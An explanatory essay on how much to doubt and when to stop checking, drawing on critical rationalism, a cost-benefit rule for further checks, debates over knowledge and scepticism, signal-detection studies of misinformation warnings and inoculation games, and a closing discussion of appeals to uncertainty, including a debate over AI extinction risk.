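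The rule also leaves open which beliefs start out with an entitlement. A child on an isolated farm whose parents have told her that the Earth is flat may well be entitled to believe it. An adult with a library nearby isn't, even if nobody has ever raised the matter with him, because he could easily have come across the objections. A presumption that suits one activity can also be wrong for another. Courts presume innocence partly because they think it worse to punish an innocent person than to release a guilty one. People who pack parachutes presume that each one is faulty until they have inspected it, even when they have no ground for suspicion. Where the burden of proof falls seems to depend partly on how bad a mistake would be.

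### Keeping what has survived criticism

Karl Popper and his followers do without entitlements altogether. David Miller defends the strictest version of this position in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007). He argues that no argument or experience ever justifies a claim, even partly, and that no claim needs justification. We may rationally adopt a claim or decline to, but it is irrational to *keep* one that has failed serious criticism. On his view, we learn from experience because it can show us that we are wrong.

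Miller argues that the traditional rationalist rule, to believe only what argument or experience justifies, undermines itself. Popper pointed out that argument and experience have no effect on a person who hasn't already decided to listen to them, so they can't justify that decision. So nobody should accept the traditional rule by its own standard. The critical rule doesn't have this problem, because a person may adopt it without justification and keep it for as long as it stands up to criticism.

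Deutsch applies the idea to doctors in another Nautilus essay, *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013). He argues that a patient should ask whether people have tried hard enough to find mistakes in the proposed treatment, rather than whether the doctor is more likely to be right than he is. If the patient suspects that the doctor has overlooked something unusual about his case, it would be irrational to defer to her, however much more she knows. Deutsch doesn't think fallibility is a reason for despair, since people whom medicine has cured don't conclude that they will die after all when they hear that science never proves anything.

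In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) holds that criticising a theory means finding specific flaws in it. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for what it should explain, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Saying that a theory may be false doesn't identify a flaw in it. Every rival theory, and the theory's denial, may equally be false, so this possibility gives no one a reason to move from one to another.

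Deutsch also holds that a failed prediction makes a theory problematic but doesn't refute it unless a good rival explanation is available. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but on Deutsch's account nothing refuted the theory until Einstein had a better one in 1915. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. Physicists still expect both to give correct predictions in any experiment anyone can currently propose, and Deutsch thinks they are right to. Secure theories therefore become doubtful in stages, first when somebody finds a problem and later when somebody finds a better explanation.

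The account of the Sun has survived a century of attempts to find something wrong with it, while the clerk's total has faced none. We wanted this contrast, but it is hard to say what it amounts to on Miller's view, because he insists that repeated failure to find fault with a claim does nothing to secure it. If so, the supervisor seems to have no more reason to rely on a total that three colleagues have confirmed than on one that nobody has looked at. Alan Musgrave, another follower of Popper, wrote that if Miller's interpretation is correct, critical rationalism is just irrationalism under another name. In Musgrave's own version, criticism can't justify a claim but can justify us in believing it. Miller objects that this rule has to justify itself, which is circular. Musgrave concedes this and replies that any general theory of reasonable belief will be circular.

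The colleague's recount suggests that Miller gives up too much. It is a severe test because a wrong total would almost certainly fail it and a right one would almost certainly pass. Anyone who accepts this has accepted the two probabilities behind the likelihood ratio of 95, and so should accept that passing the test makes a total more probable. We can accept Popper's and Deutsch's account of good criticism and still hold that surviving it counts in a claim's favour.

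Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders never reach solid ground, but they stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure, at least for the time being.

### When another check is worth its cost

How firm is firm enough depends on what the building has to carry, and sometimes we can calculate it. If *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if we rely on it and it is wrong, and *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, then a check that costs *c* is worth making when

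*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 and $1,000 depends on the claim. Even a perfect check (*d* = 1) is then worth at most 10 cents, and hardly anybody would add up sixty figures for that.

The clerk's total starts with a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. Suppose that having a colleague add the column again costs $10 in time, and that each agreement multiplies the odds that the total is right by 95, as before. The table shows the maximum value of one further check.

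| Colleagues who have agreed | Chance the total is wrong | Value of a perfect check, $1,000 at stake | Value of a perfect check, $1,000,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 856 | $1.17 | $1,168 |
| 2 | 1 in 81,226 | 1.2 cents | $12.31 |
| 3 | 1 in 7.7 million | 0.01 cents | 13 cents |

The supervisor should stop after asking one colleague if $1,000 is at stake, and after asking three if $1,000,000 is at stake. So Wittgenstein's question about the twenty people has an answer that isn't arbitrary, though it changes with the stakes.

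The figures assume that the colleagues make their mistakes independently. But there might be, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance that they have all read the same smudged 7 as a 1, and a fourth colleague would then read it that way too. With $1,000,000 at stake, comparing the column with the original receipts would be worth up to $100, but having it added again would be worth almost nothing.

Astronomers seem to divide their effort in much the same way. They still measure the solar spectrum, but mainly to settle whether the heavier elements make up 1.4 or 1.6 per cent of the Sun, a question on which a new result could easily change their minds. Hardly anyone would pay for an instrument just to find out whether the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium.

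Thresholds for acting on a belief work similarly. If a person gains *G* when a claim is true and loses *L* when it is false, she should act on it when her credence is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). For the earlier bet on the Sun, with £1 to gain and £1,000 to lose, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so a credence of 0.9999 was high enough to take the bet and 0.9949 wasn't.

Higher stakes can justify a check without making the claim any less probable. A surgical team confirms which kidney to remove even when nobody has any doubt. The supervisor who calls in a third colleague because $1,000,000 depends on the total is as confident in it as before, but now needs to be more confident. Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, have argued that high stakes can nevertheless deprive a person of knowledge, and Lewis's rule about degrees of belief has the same effect. On such views, the supervisor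 may know that the total is right when $1,000 depends on it but not when $1,000,000 does, even though the evidence is the same.

The calculation also requires an estimate of the chance of error, which is easy to get for a clerk whose past work has been marked but very hard to get for a new theory. Overconfident people who use their own estimates will stop checking too soon.

### Knowing, or only being entitled to stop

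Barry Stroud would say that none of this answers the sceptic. The calculation shows when it is sensible for the supervisor to stop checking, not when he knows the total is right. Stroud thinks the ordinary practices Austin appeals to may have the same limit.

Like Klein, Stroud (1984) is unconvinced by the argument from human mistakes. *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* compares the senses to a car that starts every morning for two years at sea level and then fails once, in freezing weather, on top of a high mountain. That failure is no reason to stop trusting the car at home. Stroud's sceptic relies instead on Descartes's point that even in the best conditions a person might be dreaming.

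Stroud adapts an example from Thompson Clarke to show that a claim to know something can be reasonable and still be false. Soldiers learn from a manual that any aircraft with features x, y and z is of type F. Another type, G, looks exactly the same from the ground. Their instructors leave it out because Gs are rare, outdated and harmless, and it matters far more that no F gets through. A spotter sees x, y and z and says he knows the plane is an F. His claim is reasonable, and there would be no point in correcting him in the middle of a war. But he doesn't know it, because for all he can tell the plane is a G. Stroud suggests that all our claims to know things about the world could be like this. We would then be ignoring certain possibilities to save time, and mistaking what is convenient to assume for knowledge.

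Adam Leite answers this in *Is Fallibility an Epistemological Shortcoming?*. He agrees that a claim can be appropriate without being true, but points out that this is no reason to think our appropriate claims are false. The sceptic has to show that practical pressure makes us apply too low a standard, and the example doesn't show it. If the spotter could say "I know" just because Gs didn't matter, he would still be able to say it after learning about them, and he wouldn't be. A general who knew about the Gs would act on the spotter's report, but still wouldn't say that the spotter knew the plane was an F. Under pressure, people who lack knowledge set aside the question of whether they know and act on their best judgement, without lowering the standard for knowledge.

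Leite thinks the spotter's claim was reasonable because he was ignorant of the Gs through no fault of his own. To show that this doesn't depend on the war, he describes an eighteenth-century ornithologist who identifies a bird in flight by the accepted marks of its species. A very rare second species looks the same from the ground, but nobody has discovered it yet. The ornithologist's claim to know what the bird is is false but reasonable, even though he isn't in a hurry and nothing practical depends on it.

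A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) makes the related point that the spotters lack a crucial fact, which readers of the example know, while no corresponding fact seems to be missing in our own case. A sceptic might answer that the possibility of dreaming corresponds to the Gs. But the spotter withdraws his claim when he hears about the Gs, whereas everybody already knows about dreams, and people still say, even after careful thought, that they know what is in front of them. This difference favours Leite, since it suggests that our ordinary standards never required us to rule out dreaming.

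Still, Stroud is right about the calculation. When another check isn't worth the effort, the supervisor should stop, whether or not he knows that the total is correct. Saying that we can get by without knowledge would be a poor reply to Descartes. Stroud points out that if Descartes's argument works, we lose our knowledge of ordinary things like tables and chairs. We lose our knowledge of other people too, so we couldn't even console ourselves that they see things as we do. But the supervisor only wants to know whether to have the column added again, and a doubt about whether any columns or colleagues exist gives him no reason to prefer one answer.

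### Degrees without a line

Lewis remarks that whether we can truly say that jurors know matters less to them than "what we should believe to what degree" and whether they should vote to convict. Some probabilists, including Jeffrey, go further and propose dropping the notion of acceptance. They would give the clerk's total a credence of 0.9, rising to about 0.999 after one recount, and the Sun's composition a higher credence still. Since accepting a claim adds nothing to having a credence in it, they see no precise point at which to draw the line.

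Deutsch dislikes appeals to probability as much as he dislikes foundations. He thinks they offer only false reassurance, and asks whether anyone can be infallibly right about the probability that they are right. Nobody can, but an estimate doesn't have to be infallible to be useful. An insurer who charges $50 for a policy on an equation can still make a profit if the fair price is really $48.

A more serious difficulty is that people have to take some things as given before they can work out how probable anything else is. To give the total a probability of 0.999, the supervisor assumed, among other things, that his colleague had used the right sheet of paper. He could give that assumption a probability, but only by assuming something else, and no one has time to do this for everything. Decisions also don't come in degrees, because the supervisor either sends the invoice or doesn't, and the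 jury either convicts or acquits.

A rational line between accepted and doubted claims therefore depends on one's purpose and can later move. It is reasonable to treat a claim as settled when its chance of being false is too small to affect what one is doing, and to reopen it when new evidence or a larger risk makes that chance matter. A physicist who models the inside of the Sun can take it as given that hydrogen and helium make up more than 98 per cent of it. She would be unwise to take the share of heavier elements as given, and will probably run her model twice, with 1.4 per cent and with 1.6.

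## What happens when people are told to doubt in general?

The supervisor and the physicist doubt particular things for particular reasons, but most of us more often hear vaguer advice, such as to be sceptical of what we read online. Psychologists have tested how such advice affects people's beliefs, mostly in experiments on fake news.

### Better at judging, or just harder to convince

Someone who rejects more false claims after a warning may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or may just have become harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static.

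In this theory, every claim seems more or less plausible to a person. True claims seem more plausible on average than false ones, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she is guessing. Her criterion is how plausible a claim has to seem before she accepts it.

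Suppose that before a general warning she accepts 80 per cent of the true claims she reads and 40 per cent of the false ones. Afterwards she accepts 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. To calculate d′, we find the point on a standard bell curve that has each percentage of the area below it, written *z*, and subtract:

before: *z*(0.8) − *z*(0.4) = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

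after: *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.2) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

The usual measure of the criterion is minus the average of the same two *z* values. A higher figure means a stricter criterion, and hers rises from about −0.3 to 0.3. So the warning has made her harder to convince but no better at telling true from false.

She may well think she has improved, because she now rejects 80 per cent of false claims instead of 60. If half of what she reads is true, 75 per cent of the claims she accepts are true, up from 67. But the share of true claims among those she rejects has also risen, from a quarter to a third. Whether she makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how much of what she reads is true.

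| Share of claims that are true | Mistakes per 100 claims before the warning | Mistakes per 100 claims after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 38 | 22 |

The warning would help her if she were sorting a spam folder, but it would do harm if she mostly read reliable newspapers.

### Warnings about misinformation

In a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in both true and false headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe the experiment in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

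Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested several ways of countering misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most participants saw two Facebook-style posts containing fact-checks, tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Among Americans, news coverage of misinformation that didn't say how rare it is lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 points and ratings of true claims by 0.125. In Poland, it lowered belief in true claims by about as much without clearly lowering belief in false ones, so people became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

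Only the fact-checks improved this ability, and only in the United States. They lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points, and one of the two versions also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.11. Unlike the news coverage, a fact-check gives people a particular claim to doubt. None of the approaches had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. In the United States, every effect had disappeared a week later, so a single warning probably does little lasting good or harm. Repeated warnings may have lasting effects, and the researchers worry about them because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

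### Games that train people to spot fake news

In the online game *Bad News*, players pose as fake news producers and try to win followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers hoped that a small dose of manipulation would protect players against later manipulation, an approach psychologists call inoculation. Early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less after playing. But some of the researchers had also collected ratings of true headlines and left them out of their main analysis.

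Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five studies of *Bad News* and a shorter game about COVID-19, this time including the true headlines. They measured how well people told true headlines from false ones on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In one study, 96 people played *Bad News* and 102 played *Tetris*. The *Bad News* players' scores went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be chance. They also became stricter by 0.47 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect in psychology. The *Tetris* players hardly changed.

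The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show better discrimination, which rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But its only true headlines were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union, which most players had surely heard many times. The researchers had made up the fake headlines, so players had much less to go on in judging those. In another study, players became stricter about a set of ambiguous headlines but not about a clearer set. This suggests that general warnings mainly weaken beliefs people were already unsure of. An astronomer who heard such a warning would probably go on believing that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, but somebody who had just read that fact for the first time might not.

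In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues had four teams of Canadian students repeat the *Tetris* comparison with more true items. Among *Bad News* players, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. Their ability to tell true posts from false ones didn't change.

One study of 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities found a much larger improvement in discrimination, of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination.

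Reviews that pool many experiments disagree:

- Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos improved discrimination without making people stricter.
- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It reports that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter without improving discrimination. Of the methods it compared, only paying people for correct answers improved discrimination, perhaps because people often know more than they bother to use.
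- *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers even more people, 85,373 in 40 studies, and finds that inoculation makes misleading content less credible by 0.35 standard deviations. It also finds that people became less willing to share such content. But it didn't measure how people responded to true claims, so it can't show whether they came to doubt those too.

Stafford finds the analysis by Simchon and colleagues impressive, and it moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. His one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If their fake headlines had obvious giveaways, for example, players could learn to spot those without getting better at judging news outside the experiments. As with methods that share a theory, more studies of the same kind can't remove a doubt that applies to all of them. Nobody has explained why the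 two signal-detection reviews disagree, so it is unclear whether inoculation improves people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news.

### Telling people what to look for

More specific advice seems to work better. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, showed 1,012 Americans 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images. One group first read general tips, such as being sceptical of information and noticing how it makes you feel. Another read about flaws in AI images, such as hands with too many fingers and garbled writing on signs. A third read no tips. Participants rated each headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

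| | No tips | General tips | Specific tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in false headlines | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Average belief in real headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Median d′ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in real headlines about as much as in false ones, and the small rise in d′ could have been due to chance. The specific tips improved discrimination slightly, and people who read them spent about two seconds longer on each headline. But the specific tips also lowered belief in real headlines as much as the general tips did, so even specific advice can make people too suspicious.

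Teaching people to spot fake images doesn't always make them doubt real ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, examples and practice with feedback. The best lesson improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering trust in real ones. Lessons that teach people to look for extra fingers will stop working once image generators stop drawing them, so people will need new lessons.

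Feedback may also help players of *Bad News*. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024) reports that players get better at telling misinformation from reliable information when they also do exercises that tell them whether they were right. In one experiment with 2,558 participants, the improvement was only 0.06 standard deviations, but players who did no exercises didn't improve. Regular feedback is probably also why weather forecasters judge their own accuracy so well.

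### Doubting only what is unwelcome

People tend to doubt the news even without being told to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pools results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve people's judgement by getting them to accept true news than to reject false news.

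They also found that people were 0.78 standard deviations more sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics, although they could tell true from false equally well whether or not it suited them. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore treat this tendency as a third factor, separate from discrimination and a person's overall criterion. This tendency can matter more than discrimination. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites research on COVID-19 vaccines in which the gap between people's criteria for pro- and anti-vaccination statements predicted their susceptibility to misinformation better than their discrimination did.

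Suppose a man accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones when he likes the conclusion, and 60 and 20 per cent when he doesn't. His d′ is about 1.1 in both cases, so he seems equally good at telling true from false among welcome and unwelcome claims. But he accepts twice as many false claims when they suit him and rejects twice as many true ones when they don't. He may see nothing wrong with this, because each time he doubts an unwelcome claim he can truthfully say that experts have been wrong before.

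In January 2006, for example, a commenter called Maurizio was debating global warming on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The scientist James Lovelock had just predicted that billions of people would die before the end of the century. Maurizio compared this with "the dire predictions years ago about the impending population disasters that never were".

The comparison gives some reason to doubt Lovelock, since he was forecasting mass death and earlier forecasts of it had failed. But Maurizio had also been waiting for "incontrovertible proof" of dramatic warming, and we can learn very little from failed population forecasts about how much greenhouse gases warm the Earth. He didn't have such proof that warming would be mild, either. If the failures show how hard it is to foresee the next hundred years, they also count against anybody who confidently predicts that little will happen.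 And to find out whether alarming forecasts do worse than reassuring ones, Maurizio would have to count the failures of both.

To his credit, Maurizio had listed the evidence that would change his mind. He also joked that greenhouse gases might have caused the rise in recorded earthquakes from 16,590 in 1990 to 29,867 in 2005. According to a footnote to the statistics that another commenter found, there were now more seismographs, and large earthquakes were about as common as before. Maurizio's general distrust of trends had led to the useful question of whether the instruments had changed, which scientists can also ask about temperature records.

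He was commenting on a post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, *How to be a real sceptic* (2005), which argues that sceptics should apply the same standard to everything. Schmidt says that people who distrust a mountain of mainstream papers but trust one obscure paper completely are probably picking whatever supports their side. He similarly tells people who compare themselves to Galileo that we celebrate Galileo because he was right, not because the authorities persecuted him.

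### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Scott Alexander calls another selective use of doubt the "safe uncertainty fallacy." In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he describes it as arguing that a situation is so uncertain that we have no idea how it will go, and "Therefore, it'll be fine." He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that we should go ahead with artificial intelligence and that nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press.

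Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He considers three ways to defend that conclusion:

- **Few things have ever come close to wiping out humanity, so this one probably won't.** We have no record of alien starships to consult, and with artificial intelligence we can choose the record that gives the answer we want. About a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone. But about a dozen times, on Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has appeared, and each time it wiped out the one before.
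- **Disaster is only one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is about 1 per cent.** The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and we could make the risk as small as we liked by thinking of more harmless stories. But the stories aren't equally likely, and we could divide disaster into as many versions as we liked too.
- **Nobody has proved that disaster will happen, so we should assume that it won't.** Alexander compares doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

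Cowen calls every possible future "distant", which may be true of futures we describe in detail. But either artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe or it won't, and those two possibilities can't both be improbable. Alexander put the chance of human extinction at 33 per cent and thought Cowen should give a figure too. He says that if we knew nothing, we should say 50 per cent, and that anyone who gives a much lower figure is relying on further information and should say what it is.

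Cowen offers one argument that doesn't rest on uncertainty alone. He says that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things might hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic. This is a specific reason to distrust long arguments about the future, and Alexander doesn't really answer it. To know how much weight to give it, we would need to find out whether people who think at length about possible disasters do overestimate the risk. Even if they do, the risk might still be large enough to matter.

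### When it is fair to appeal to uncertainty

It is fair to remind people that they could be wrong if they claim to be certain, or if they give a range too narrow for the evidence. It is also fair to say that a particular quantity is uncertain. Schmidt's example is the indirect effect of aerosols, tiny particles in the air, on the climate. If the experts call it highly uncertain, nobody else has good grounds for being confident about it. Schmidt quotes Bertrand Russell's advice that when all the experts think there are no sufficient grounds for a positive opinion, ordinary people would do well to suspend judgement.

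It also helps if the person says which claim she doubts. One commenter who argued with Maurizio asked whether he doubted that temperatures were rising, that people were causing it, or that it would do harm, and thought only the last left room for intelligent scepticism. Doubting a forecast of harm does not by itself give someone a reason to doubt that temperatures are rising.

An appeal to uncertainty is fair only if we let uncertainty count both for and against acting. It can support waiting if waiting does little harm and we are likely to learn more soon. But it can also be a reason to take more care. Suppose the damage from warming grows with the square of the temperature rise. If we were sure of a rise of 3 degrees, the damage would be 3², or 9 units. If we thought rises of 2 and 4 degrees equally likely, the average would still be 3 degrees, but the expected damage would be (4 + 16)/2,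 or 10 units. So if someone persuades us that the forecast is less certain than we thought, we have a reason to spend a little more on preventing the warming.
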